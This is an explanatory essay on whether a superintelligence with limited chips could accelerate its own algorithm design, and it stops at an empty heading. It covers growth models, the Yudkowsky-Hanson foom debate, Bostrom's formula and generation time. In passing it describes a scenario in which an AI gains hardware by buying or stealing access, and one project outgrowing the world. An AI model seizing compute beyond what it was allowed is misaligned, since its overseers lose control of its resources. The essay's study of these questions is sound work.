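# Could a superintelligence speed up its own algorithm design on limited hardware?

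## What the question asks and how the loop works

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that leads to better AI systems, which then do the next round of research. The mathematician I. J. Good described a version of it in 1965. AI companies now run part of the process. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of November 2026, AI agents write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. The Institute uses the term only when humans don't intervene, though other writers use it more loosely.

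A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including AI research. The question is whether such a system, running on a fixed or slowly growing stock of chips, could speed up its own algorithm design. It could almost certainly improve its algorithms to some degree, unless they are already close to perfect, since human researchers improve AI algorithms every year. It is harder to know whether each gain would speed up the next. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the evidence comes from human research and present AI, and some of that evidence applies to a superintelligence much better than the rest.

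Holding the hardware fixed is a fair assumption for the first few months. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, separates three ways AI could improve AI, each with its own delay. The delay for better software is mostly the time it takes to train a new model, around three months. Better chip designs take many months to manufacture, and more chip factories take years to build. A superintelligence would therefore work for some time with roughly the chips it started with, plus whatever its owner could buy.

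### Hardware and algorithms

Compute is computing power, counted in chips or in arithmetic operations. A developer can get a better AI system by using more of it, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, a language model that was mostly a scaled-up GPT-2. A developer can also improve everything other than compute, which Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls "software". This includes the architecture of the neural network, the training method, the data, and the "scaffolding", which is code around a finished model that lets it use tools or work through a long task. OpenAI made ChatGPT through software improvements, by adapting an existing model, GPT-3.5, for conversation. Data is not an algorithm in the usual sense, but better data needs no new chips either, and most writers on the subject count the two together.

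Researchers measure this kind of progress by picking a level of performance, such as a certain score at recognising images, and comparing how much compute different algorithms need to reach it. An algorithm that needs a tenth as much compute as another has ten times its algorithmic efficiency. Training efficiency refers to the compute used to build a model, and inference efficiency to the compute used to run it.

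Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If this year's algorithms are four times as efficient as last year's, a thousand chips now do what four thousand would have done a year ago. This conveniently puts hardware and software on one scale. But efficiency compares two ways of reaching the same performance, so it misses cases in which a new system does something its predecessors could not do at all. For example, nobody has a good way to quantify the gain from raw GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT.

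The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) observes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a model of rising efficiency describes an "efficiency explosion" and leaves out intelligence itself. Even unlimited effective compute might not make a system good at tasks with no clean way to grade the answers, because much recent training depends on such grading. But a system that does AI research can also look for gains in intelligence, so Ord treats the efficiency models as something like a lower bound.

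### Once round the loop

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce, and that workforce produces better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce further. When the improvements come from software alone, with no new chips, this is the software feedback loop.

Suppose a stock of chips can run 1,000 AI researchers, and these researchers find a way to halve the compute each of them needs, with no loss of quality. This doubles inference efficiency, so the same chips can now run 2,000 researchers or, if the hardware allows it, the same 1,000 at twice the speed. Either way, the chips yield twice as much research labour. Human science has no equivalent: a chemist who finds a better catalyst, for example, does not thereby double the number of chemists.

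Suppose that the 1,000 researchers make training twice as efficient instead. They would probably still use the full amount of compute, and train a successor as good as one that would previously have taken twice as many chips. Using half the compute to train another system just like themselves would be of little use. The successor would be more capable, but it may also need more compute to run, in which case the chips would hold fewer copies of it. After training, the same chips can be used to run the successor. Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy, so a developer with enough chips to train a system usually has enough to run a great many copies.

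More copies, faster copies and better systems are not neatly interchangeable. Doubling the number of copies will not halve the time if they duplicate each other's work or if the problem has steps that must come in order. Faster copies get through those steps sooner, but they still have to wait for slow experiments to end. Better systems may find ideas that no number of weaker ones would. Chan and colleagues say that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius. The usual models nevertheless convert all three into a single quantity of research labour. Chan and colleagues call one common conversion, which counts capability in direct proportion to training efficiency, potentially questionable.

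A small stock of chips must be divided among running the researchers, testing their ideas and training the successor, which the arithmetic above leaves out. Compute used to test ideas is called experimental compute, and using more chips for it leaves fewer to run researchers.

### Getting more out of hardware, and getting more hardware

Better algorithms let a system use more hardware in two senses. The simpler one is that the system gets more out of the chips it already has. For example, *Measuring hardware overhang* reports that the modern chess program Stockfish, running on an ordinary 1994 computer, plays at the level of Deep Blue, the supercomputer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

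Better algorithms can also make additional chips worth having. If an algorithm stops improving beyond a certain size, ten times as many chips will do little for it, but a new algorithm may remove that limit. And when each chip produces twice as much valuable work, its owner can afford to rent or buy more chips. A system that began on little hardware might therefore come to use a lot of it, as fast as its owner can obtain chips.

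The two senses do not always coincide, because some improvements are scale-dependent, meaning they help much more when there is a lot of compute to apply them to. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Such a discovery is a strong reason to acquire more chips, but it does little for a system that cannot get them.

"Hardware overhang" usually means unused potential in existing chips, but its definition varies. *Hardware overhang*, by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, defines it as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when the software is written, so there can be many such systems as soon as there is one. If the software instead arrives while the hardware to run it is still expensive, powerful AI systems stay rare for a while. The *computing overhang* entry on the wiki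 of the forum LessWrong focuses on algorithms, defining an overhang as what appears when new algorithms use existing computing power far more efficiently than the old ones did.

The forum post *Taboo “compute overhang”* advises against using the term without a definition, and the discussion beneath it gives a good reason. With arbitrarily good algorithms, very little hardware would be enough for human-level AI, so it means almost nothing to say that enough hardware exists without considering which algorithms somebody could actually find. Another comment offers the sense that best fits a superintelligence, comparing what the first such system gets out of its compute with what a later design, after a few rounds of improvement, could get out of the same compute. In what follows, hardware overhang means that existing hardware could do far more than it does with present algorithms. If the overhang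 is large, the software feedback loop could improve algorithms a great deal even on a few chips.

### Three outcomes

The loop could accelerate, hold steady or fade. Forethought's 2025 analysis of AI R&D automation uses a toy model to show what determines the outcome. In the model, the hardware is fixed and at first runs one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. Every paper represents the same amount of progress. The first doubling of inference efficiency takes two papers, after which the same chips can run two researchers, then four after the next doubling, and so on. The outcome depends only on how many papers the later doublings take.

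| Outcome | Papers needed for the first, second and third doublings | Months each doubling takes |
|---|---|---|
| Fading | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| Steady | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Accelerating | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |

Progress gets harder in every row, but the workforce also doubles each time. If the number of papers needed doubles too, the two effects cancel and every doubling takes two months. If the number triples, each doubling takes longer than the last, and if it grows by only half, each doubling takes less time. Economists express this comparison as a single number, r, and the loop accelerates when r is above 1.

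Forethought and others use the term "software intelligence explosion" for a large acceleration of AI progress driven by this loop alone. Taken literally, the bottom row of the table reaches infinite efficiency after eight months, because 2 + 1.5 + 1.125 and so on adds up to 8. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this would happen. Some factor the model leaves out would start to dominate first, and the model is useful only until then.

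The labels can also make progress sound slower than it is. The fading loop in the top row still raises efficiency eightfold in nine and a half months, and the steady loop raises it 64-fold in a year. A sudden jump in speed can also be mistaken for acceleration. When AI systems take over research from a much smaller number of people, the pace may rise sharply at once, but Forethought notes that it may then fall back if the loop is too weak. A superintelligence would probably start during or after that jump, so a few months of very fast progress would be weak evidence of which row of the table it was in.

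### What "gradual" could mean

The loop moves in steps, though the table treats progress as smooth. Each better AI has to be finished before it can contribute to the next one. "Generation time" is Ord's term for how long one trip round the loop takes. Microphone feedback also grows in steps, one each time the sound crosses from the loudspeaker to the microphone, but those steps are too short to hear. In AI, the generation time depends on which part of the system changes. A new scaffold around a model may take seconds to produce, while a new round of basic training may take months. Ord expects the fast loops to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

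"Gradual" can mean that each step is small or that progress takes a long time, and one can be true without the other. A system that became 1 percent more efficient every hour would never make a noticeable leap, yet its efficiency would double in under three days. One that became ten times as efficient in a single jump every five years would make enormous leaps but progress slowly in calendar time. Forethought says explicitly that its case for an explosion requires no sudden jumps in capability, just ordinary improvements feeding back into research. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, points out that a larger gain in one generation does not necessarily shorten the next, and that gains over a few generations do not establish that the process will keep accelerating.

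### What could stop it

Chan and colleagues list hard-to-automate tasks as one of the frictions that slow the loop. This friction matters a great deal for present AI systems but much less for a superintelligence, which by definition does AI research better than people do. A superintelligence would still face four obstacles.

- New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so each doubling of efficiency may take much more work than the last.
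- Researchers have to test many of their ideas, and a fixed stock of chips can run only so many experiments.
- Some steps take a long time however able the researcher is, above all training runs, which can last three months or more.
- There are ceilings on what a given stock of chips can do, whether they come from physics, from the limits of neural networks or from a lack of training data, and nobody knows how far above the first superintelligence they lie.

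## The early arguments for and against a runaway loop

The case for an intelligence explosion began with a single paragraph in Good's (1965) *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, the machine could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He thought it more likely than not that people would build such a machine in the twentieth century.

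Good got the date wrong, but that doesn't damage his argument. Its weak point is the step from better machines to an explosion. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 percent better than itself, the successor manages a further 5 percent, the next one 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, just as Good said, yet none is ever more than about 21 percent better than the first. Good's paragraph leaves open how much better each new design is and how much harder the next one becomes.

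The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who calls the missing assumption the "proportionality thesis". It holds that, within some class of systems, an increase in intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. Good offered no argument for this, and he admitted how little a human could foresee about the later machines, asking "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

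### Reinvested intelligence

Yudkowsky had already defended a fast explosion, which he and the economist Robin Hanson called "foom", in a long exchange of blog posts with Hanson in 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, by Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), collects the posts. In a passage that *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes, Yudkowsky predicted that one AI's capability would pull far ahead of everything around it within weeks or hours.

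In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky asks what a mind gains by using its thinking to improve its own thinking. He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built in Chicago in 1942. A reactor's multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Yudkowsky describes three analogous possibilities for AI.

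- In an "intelligence fizzle", each round of reinvestment returns much less than the last. Many search problems need exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance, so returns might grow only as the logarithm of the work put in. A system that put in a million units of work would get back six (using logarithms to base 10). After reinvesting those six, it would still get back about six.
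- In an "intelligence combustion", AI behaves like the world economy, in which people have reinvested their discoveries for many decades and growth has stayed roughly exponential. AI would gradually raise the growth rate as it took over more of the work. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson.
- In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 and each round is short. This is the possibility Yudkowsky defends.

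Yudkowsky concludes that an AI's growth should be well above the human curve, mainly because human researchers have never been able to reinvest in their own brains. People invented farming, science and computers, and each invention helped with later ones, but human brains kept the same size, speed and basic wiring. An AI could put its gains into a larger, faster or better-designed mind.

This is a good argument that the pace would rise, but not that it would keep rising. Human progress relied on other kinds of reinvestment, such as larger populations, more schooling and better tools. Even if AI adds a stronger kind, returns could diminish quickly enough to cancel its effect.

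Yudkowsky's account of the reactor also shows how much the length of each round matters. The Chicago pile had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. With the same k, it would have doubled every tenth of a second if 0.6 percent of the neutrons hadn't come out late, from the further breakdown of fission products. In Yudkowsky's AI scenario, the quick rounds come from rewriting software, or from buying or stealing access to far more of the hardware that already exists. Neither requires a new chip factory. The scenario relies on a large hardware overhang, which a system that can't get more chips can exploit only by rewriting its software.

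### Two pieces of evidence for reinvestment

Yudkowsky uses Moore's Law, the trend for computing power to double about every 18 months, to test his view. If the engineers themselves ran on the computers they were improving, they would think twice as fast after the first 18 months. The next doubling would then take nine months, the one after that four and a half, and computing speed would become infinite after 36 months. He doesn't believe the figure, but he does believe that progress would accelerate. He also makes the stronger claim that any regular rise in difficulty steep enough to prevent an explosion would wrongly imply that human engineers could get only slower-than-exponential improvement.

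That claim is too strong. It holds if the number of engineers stayed constant, but an industry that keeps multiplying its research effort can improve exponentially even when ideas are getting much harder to find. Yudkowsky notes that Intel's spending on researchers and factories grew exponentially. His example still works because, as he also notes, computing power doubled in less time than the investment did. Each doubling of effort therefore produced more than a doubling of output, which is the condition for a loop to accelerate.

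Other industries look less favourable. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, an essay on gwern.net, cites a 2013 comparison by Nagy and colleagues of industries with exponentially falling costs. Production in these industries doubled faster than costs halved, so costs fell by less than half with each doubling of output. Comparing the two doubling times is the right test, but neither comparison settles the question for a system on fixed hardware, because production is only a rough stand-in for research and chips are not algorithms.

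His other evidence comes from human evolution. Natural selection improved the brains of human ancestors over millions of years, and the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If each improvement had been many times harder than the last, the later step should have taken far longer.

Yudkowsky calls this version "incredibly oversimplified" and objects that *Homo erectus* may be a milestone only because it lived long enough ago to have its own species name, in which case the two steps need not be equal cognitively. The record also ends at human intelligence, below the point where a superintelligence would start.

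Another problem is that the hardware also grew during human evolution. Humans have about four times as much cortex as chimpanzees. When announcing the paper, Yudkowsky said he reads this growth as a sign that the brain's wiring was improving, which made extra tissue more useful. This fits the earlier point that better algorithms can make additional chips worth having. But it also means that some of the gain in human evolution came from extra hardware, which a superintelligence with a fixed stock of chips could not add.

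### Hanson's small innovations

Hanson's objection starts from tools that help make better tools. In the debate he imagines a company, UberTool, that plans to improve a set of such tools in secret until it can take over most industries. He says loops like this usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

Hanson's real example is the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson argues that the tools never seem to have made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools. He thinks a tool needs thousands of small insights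 as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually build up across a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky's answer in the debate was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood the idea. The researcher Katja Grace illustrated it with a calculation in *Superintelligence 6*, a 2014 reading-group guide. If Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster and its employees spend 0.5 percent of their working time searching, the company saves 0.05 percent of its work time, so its next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. If Google's products did nearly everything its employees needed to do, the same 10 percent gain might make the staff close to 10 percent more productive.

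Like the search engine, Engelbart's tools probably sped up parts of the work but left most of the thinking to people. A superintelligence would do all the thinking itself, so his failure is weak evidence about what it could do.

The claim about small insights is harder to dismiss. Hanson made it as early as 1998, in a message that Yudkowsky (1998) quoted in a mailing list reply. Hanson wrote that if AI progress came mostly from half a dozen big ideas, somebody could fit them on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good at AI programming as anyone else. That was plainly not so. According to AI Impacts' notes on his views, he later pointed to data showing that citations do not come in large lumps in any academic field. Muehlhauser quotes him as saying that in 60 years of AI research, the high-level design of systems had mattered only modestly for performance.

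If progress comes from many small steps, it would be smooth, but it could still be fast with enough researchers. A superintelligence could supply them by running many copies of itself. Limited hardware would reduce the number of copies, and copies may not replace a community of researchers. The critic Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argues that present AI agents share the same training, so they tend to converge on the same tasks, whereas a self-improving loop needs variety. A superintelligence might be able to create that variety deliberately, but nobody has shown that it could.

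Hanson also objected to the "local" part of Yudkowsky's prediction, arguing that no single project is likely to outgrow the rest of the world if innovations leak and many parties contribute. This is a reasonable point about who would win, but it has less bearing on whether the algorithms would improve faster and faster, since a loop can accelerate inside one project or across many.

### Bostrom's formula

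The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the dispute into a formula in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

*rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance*

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. According to Grace's guide, Bostrom expects optimization power to rise once AI reaches human level, because success will attract money and people. It rises faster after what he calls "crossover", when the AI does most of the work of improving itself. A superintelligence that runs its own algorithm research is already past this point.

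After crossover, how intelligence grows depends on recalcitrance. Benthall (2017) works out two cases in *Don't Fear the Reaper*. Let *I* be intelligence and *aI + b* be optimization power, where *aI* is the system's own contribution and *b* is outside help. If recalcitrance is a constant, *k* (not the reactor's k), then *dI/dt = (aI + b)/k*, and intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance instead rises with intelligence, as *cI + d*, then *dI/dt = (aI + b)/(cI + d)*. As *I* becomes large, *b* and *d* stop mattering and the rate approaches *a/c*. Growth is then linear, so the system improves by the same amount each month.

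To illustrate the difference, suppose intelligence *I* starts at 1 and recalcitrance starts at 10, with time measured in months. Suppose also that the system does all the research itself, so optimization power equals *I*.

| Recalcitrance as intelligence rises | Months for the first, second and third doublings |
|---|---|
| Rises in proportion | 10, 20, 40 |
| Stays constant | 6.9, 6.9, 6.9 |
| Falls in proportion | 5, 2.5, 1.25 |

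Constant recalcitrance produces the steady loop of the earlier toy model, in which every doubling takes equally long. People often call this an explosion, but whether it is one depends on the growth rate. A blog post from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, points out that a savings account at 1 percent interest also grows exponentially, yet it does not produce a wealth explosion.

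A more basic weakness of the formula is that Bostrom gives no unit for intelligence. The same progress can look linear on one scale and exponential on another. In chess, each doubling of computing power adds roughly the same number of rating points, so a program whose rating rises linearly may be using its computing power exponentially more efficiently. "Linear growth" therefore means little until somebody chooses what to measure, which is one reason later models mostly use algorithmic efficiency.

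Benthall writes that Bostrom never mentions that recalcitrance could rise. Grace's summary suggests that he does, since it includes diminishing returns for several routes to greater intelligence, such as emulated brains. But as she reconstructs it, the argument still depends on recalcitrance not growing much between crossover and superintelligence, and she did not find the chapter's overall case convincing.

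Grace is particularly doubtful about the easy gains that Bostrom thinks might await a new human-level AI. It could read the whole internet, for instance, or its owners could buy far more hardware. Grace asks why its developers wouldn't have done both already. These are also one-off gains. Her objection is even stronger for a superintelligence, because its developers would have had longer to use up the easy gains, but it is weaker for gains that only a superintelligence could find.

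Benthall goes further and argues that prediction, which he considers an essential part of intelligence, has limits that no algorithm can exceed. A system can't do better than updating its beliefs perfectly, and it can't compute faster than its hardware allows. Beyond that, it needs new data from the outside world. He concludes that a self-improving system would mainly need faster hardware and better data. These limits are real, but he doesn't estimate how far below them a system would start. The exact calculation he describes takes far too much computation for most real problems, so practical systems approximate, and better approximations could improve their performance a great deal on the same chips.

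### A worse self-improver comes first

The AI researcher Paul Christiano made the best-known version of the argument for gradual change in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that is great at improving itself, someone will build one that is mediocre at it, which will also speed up research, but by less. Research should therefore start accelerating early and gain speed over time, and weaker systems should already have changed the world when the first very powerful one arrives. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

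Yudkowsky goes through the essay line by line in a published discussion (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He accepts that a worse system will come first, but thinks it may come only a month or an hour earlier and change very little. He says there is a huge difference in behaviour between a reactor with a multiplication factor of 0.999 and one with a factor of 1.001.

In the long run it is. But a loop in which every round produces 1.001 times the improvement of the round before needs almost 700 rounds to double its pace, and after 1,000 rounds its total gains are less than three times those of a loop with a factor of 0.999. The doubling takes more than 170 years if each round lasts three months, and under 12 minutes if each lasts one second. Crossing the threshold is sudden only if the rounds are very short or the factor quickly climbs well past 1. Yudkowsky may expect both, but the reactor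 example alone doesn't give a reason to.

Yudkowsky gives a better reason from biology. Chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that humans have, but far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Christiano answers that evolution didn't select for that kind of usefulness, whereas AI developers do, so they should find the useful intermediate designs that evolution skipped. Yudkowsky replies that the human case still proves that a fairly small change in a mind's design can bring a very large gain in what it can do. He's right that this is possible, but we can't infer from one example how often it happens, or whether another such jump lies beyond human level.

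Events since then have supported Christiano's view that mediocre self-improvers would come before a superintelligence. AI companies already use systems that do part of their research under human direction. If weaker systems keep improving algorithms, progress will already be fast when the first superintelligence arrives, and many of the easier gains will already have been made.

Continuous progress can still be fast. The blog post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep although each point is barely higher or lower than the point a millimetre away. Even Christiano's "slow" takeoff ends with an economy that doubles in a year.

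### How quickly returns diminish

Both sides of the debate could find precedents. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper lists twelve facts that might bear on the question. They seem to conflict, but he argues that all of them are true and describe different kinds of investment. Each increase in Intel's investment returned more than it cost. The returns in science may be much lower. The number of papers doubles about every 27 years, but he doubts that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He warns against picking a favourite precedent and assuming that AI will follow it.

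Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about which evidence to trust. Hanson's argument from past tools takes the "outside view", which expects a new case to turn out like similar past ones. Yudkowsky prefers to study the causes behind a trend, since the trend may break when they change. He once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil why his chart had Moore's Law continuing at its usual pace even after computers became a billion times as powerful as a human brain. If such machines were designing the chips, it would be strange for progress to continue at the same pace. But a causal model can also go wrong, because whoever builds it has to guess how quickly further progress gets harder, which no one has observed directly.

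Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down a curve relating research effort to improvement, in a form that past data could contradict. For a superintelligence on fixed hardware, the relevant curve is the one for algorithms. The early arguments give good reasons to expect some diminishing returns, but we cannot determine from them how steeply returns diminish.

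## Growth models with the hardware held fixed

In 1995, the economist Charles Jones published an equation relating research effort to improvement. It can explain why economic growth stayed roughly constant through the twentieth century while the number of researchers grew exponentially. Most recent models of the software feedback loop use Jones's equation but replace the human researchers with AI systems.

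### The Jones equation

Applied to AI, the equation is

*dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)*

- *A* is algorithmic efficiency, and *dA/dt* is how fast it is rising.
- *L* is research labour, or the number of researchers at work.
- *δ* (delta) is a constant for how productive each researcher is.
- *λ* (lambda) is how much faster progress goes when more researchers work at once. Doubling their number multiplies the pace by 2^λ. If λ is 1, the pace doubles. If λ is 0.7, it rises only 1.6-fold, because the researchers partly duplicate each other's work.
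- *β* (beta) is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. After each doubling of efficiency, the next doubling takes 2^β times as much work.

Suppose β is 1, the number of researchers stays the same, and the first doubling of efficiency takes them a year. The second takes two years and the third takes four. With a constant workforce, each doubling takes longer than the last for any β above zero, so keeping the doubling time steady requires more and more researchers.

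If the workforce grows at a steady rate, efficiency eventually grows λ/β times as fast. This ratio is r, the returns to research effort, so researchers can estimate r by comparing past growth in efficiency with past growth in research effort.

### Closing the loop

When AI systems do all the research, the size of the workforce depends on their own efficiency. Let *C* be the stock of compute, measured as the number of AI researchers it could run at the starting efficiency. Doubling efficiency doubles the number it can run, so *L = C · A*. Putting this into the Jones equation gives

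*dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)*

and dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate:

*growth rate = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)*

If the hardware is fixed, *A* is the only term on the right-hand side that changes. When λ > β, or equivalently r = λ/β > 1, the exponent is positive, so every gain in efficiency raises the growth rate and the loop accelerates. When λ < β, every gain lowers the growth rate.

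The same result follows from comparing one doubling of efficiency with the next. After efficiency doubles, the larger workforce makes progress 2^λ times as fast, but the next doubling takes 2^β times as much work, so it takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last one. Forethought's toy model sets λ to 1 and considers three cases, in which the number of papers needed for each successive doubling triples, doubles or rises by half. These cases correspond to an r of about 0.63, 1 and 1.7.

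Here r always means λ/β, while Ord uses r for the exponent 1+λ−β. Both are above 1 exactly when the loop accelerates, but their values can differ. For example, if λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, λ/β is 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.25.

Compute appears in the equation only in the constant C^λ, so limited hardware affects how fast the loop runs but not whether it accelerates. If λ is 1, a system with a tenth of the chips takes ten times as long for each doubling, but the ratio of each doubling time to the previous one stays the same. This would not hold if a shortage of compute for experiments held back research, because the equation leaves experiments out.

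If hardware grows slowly, a fading loop's growth rate stops falling when it reaches λ/(β−λ) times the growth rate of the hardware. With λ at 0.7, β at 1 and chips doubling every two years, efficiency would eventually double about every ten months. This steady progress would last only as long as the supply of chips kept growing.

### An accelerating loop and a fading one

In the equation, Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of estimates for three areas of AI research. Their first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the current doubling time for training efficiency. Since λ − β is 0.39, each doubling raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76 percent as long. A tenfold rise in the growth rate takes about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine. The table compares their example with a loop in which λ is 0.7 and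 β is 1.0.

| | Accelerating loop | Fading loop |
|---|---|---|
| λ and β | 1.40 and 1.01 | 0.7 and 1.0 |
| r | 1.39 | 0.7 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.76 times | 1.23 times |
| First three doublings, in months | 4.5, 3.4, 2.6 | 4.5, 5.5, 6.8 |
| Ninth doubling, in months | 0.5 | 24 |
| Total for nine doublings, in months | 17 | 107 |

Both loops raise efficiency 512-fold, but the accelerating loop does so in under a year and a half, while the other takes almost nine years. By the end, the accelerating loop makes a year's worth of progress at today's pace in about five weeks. The two are hard to tell apart early on, since the first two doublings take eight months in the accelerating loop and ten in the other. The accelerating loop would feel gradual for most of its first year, but its last four doublings together take just over three months.

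In the first couple of years, the starting pace matters about as much as r. Chan and colleagues start the loop at today's pace, which assumes that full automation brings no immediate jump. Forethought guesses that the first doubling after full automation might take only a month or two. If it took one month, the accelerating loop would finish its nine doublings in under four months and the fading loop in about two years. A fading loop that starts fast could therefore do nearly as well for a while as an accelerating loop that starts slowly.

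The value of r alone also doesn't determine how sharply the pace changes. In Forethought's example with an r of 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, instead of 23 percent. This is because Forethought ignores duplicated work and sets λ to 1, which makes β about 1.43.

The λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. In Jones's account, λ is at most 1 because extra researchers get in each other's way. Chan and colleagues warn that the estimates behind their figures may attribute gains from growing compute to researchers. If r is right and only the split between λ and β is wrong, the loop still accelerates. With λ at 1 and β at 0.72, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. But if β is 1.01 and λ is 1, r is 0.99 and the loop doesn't accelerate.

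### Generation time

Taken literally, the Jones equation implies that the accelerating loop reaches infinite efficiency after about 19 months. This happens whenever r is above 1, so in this model a loop on fixed hardware either reaches infinite efficiency in a finite time or doesn't accelerate.

Ord shows that this stark choice comes from the form of the equation. If progress followed *dA/dt = A · log A* instead, efficiency would eventually outgrow every exponential curve but remain finite on every date. Equations like this are a narrow exception if improvement is continuous, but they become the normal case when the model includes generation time, which is how long one cycle of improvement takes.

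In the Jones equation, every gain speeds up research the moment someone finds it, so there is no generation time. Suppose instead that each generation takes three months. The first doubles efficiency, the next multiplies it by 4, the next by 16 and the next by 256. After a year, efficiency has risen about 33,000-fold. Growth keeps accelerating, but efficiency stays finite at every date, because only finitely many generations fit into the time available.

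Ord's theorem gives two conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient for a vertical asymptote, a date before which the curve passes every finite level. Generation times have to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period, and capability has to grow without limit over those generations.

Growth has a vertical asymptote only if infinitely many generations fit into a finite time. Generations of 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to two years. Generations of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total eventually exceeds any number of years, so there is no asymptote even if each generation multiplies capability by 2^A, which is far faster than exponential growth. If the generations shrink only slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, there is an asymptote even when the nth generation adds as little as 1/n to capability.

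Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. In the example with three-month generations, the doubling time falls from three months to 1.5, then 0.75, then less than 0.4, although every generation still takes three months. Ord suggests that AI companies might have to report their generation times, especially for training runs.

Even a moderate generation time slows growth considerably in Chan and colleagues' worked example. Suppose the AI researchers can benefit from their own discoveries only when a new model is ready, once every three months. With the example otherwise unchanged, the tenfold speed-up takes about 27 months instead of 17, and there is no longer a date at which growth becomes infinite.

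Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. He sketches a plausible course for an intelligence explosion:

- While people do all the research, progress is exponential at a human pace.
- As AI takes over, generation times fall towards machine speed and the growth rate climbs. This is the period of faster-than-exponential growth.
- When generation times can't fall any further, growth continues at a much higher but constant exponential rate.
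- As the system approaches some ceiling, progress slows and levels off.

This course depends on each generation improving the system by about the same proportion, and Ord says other patterns are possible. If he is right, much of the acceleration comes from the move from human to machine speed. A superintelligence that already does all the research might have already gone through most of that acceleration. Its progress could be extremely fast and still be close to a steady exponential.

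### Retraining

In the accelerating example, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks, far less than a three-month training run. If the loop needed a full training run for every generation, each new model would have to be about 64 times as efficient as the last to keep up that pace.

With a tenth of the chips, a training run that would have taken three months takes two and a half years, unless the developer settles for a smaller model or has already found a way to train with less compute.

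Forethought has two replies to this objection. One is that better algorithms can also shorten training. Suppose training runs take two months and efficiency improves 30-fold. The developer could use a factor of three to shorten the run to about 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to train a more capable model. If every run is somewhat shorter than the last, training time might eventually approach zero.

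Forethought also points out that the three-month length of training runs is partly a choice. Developers accept long runs because they get more out of their chips that way. If progress were very fast, a model that took months to train would be out of date by the time it was ready, so developers would have a strong reason to use shorter runs.

But efficiency gains used to shorten training runs can't also be used to increase capability. To cut a three-month run to one day on the same chips, a developer would have to use a 90-fold efficiency gain entirely for speed, which is six and a half of the nine doublings in the worked example. Forethought acknowledges that it may not be possible to keep shortening runs while keeping r as high as before.

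The other reply is that AI systems can improve without retraining. Researchers can write better scaffolding and prompts, fine-tune a model briefly, or perhaps learn to modify parts of an existing model directly. A superintelligence might find many more such methods than people have. Ord suspects that quick cycles of such changes would soon stop producing improvements if the underlying model stayed the same.

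Forethought concludes that retraining would probably delay a software intelligence explosion without preventing it. The replies make a period of acceleration plausible, since training times could fall far below three months, but they are a much weaker argument for indefinite acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. In that model, once research is very fast, the length of the development cycle becomes the main limit on how fast improvements can compound.

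### What A measures

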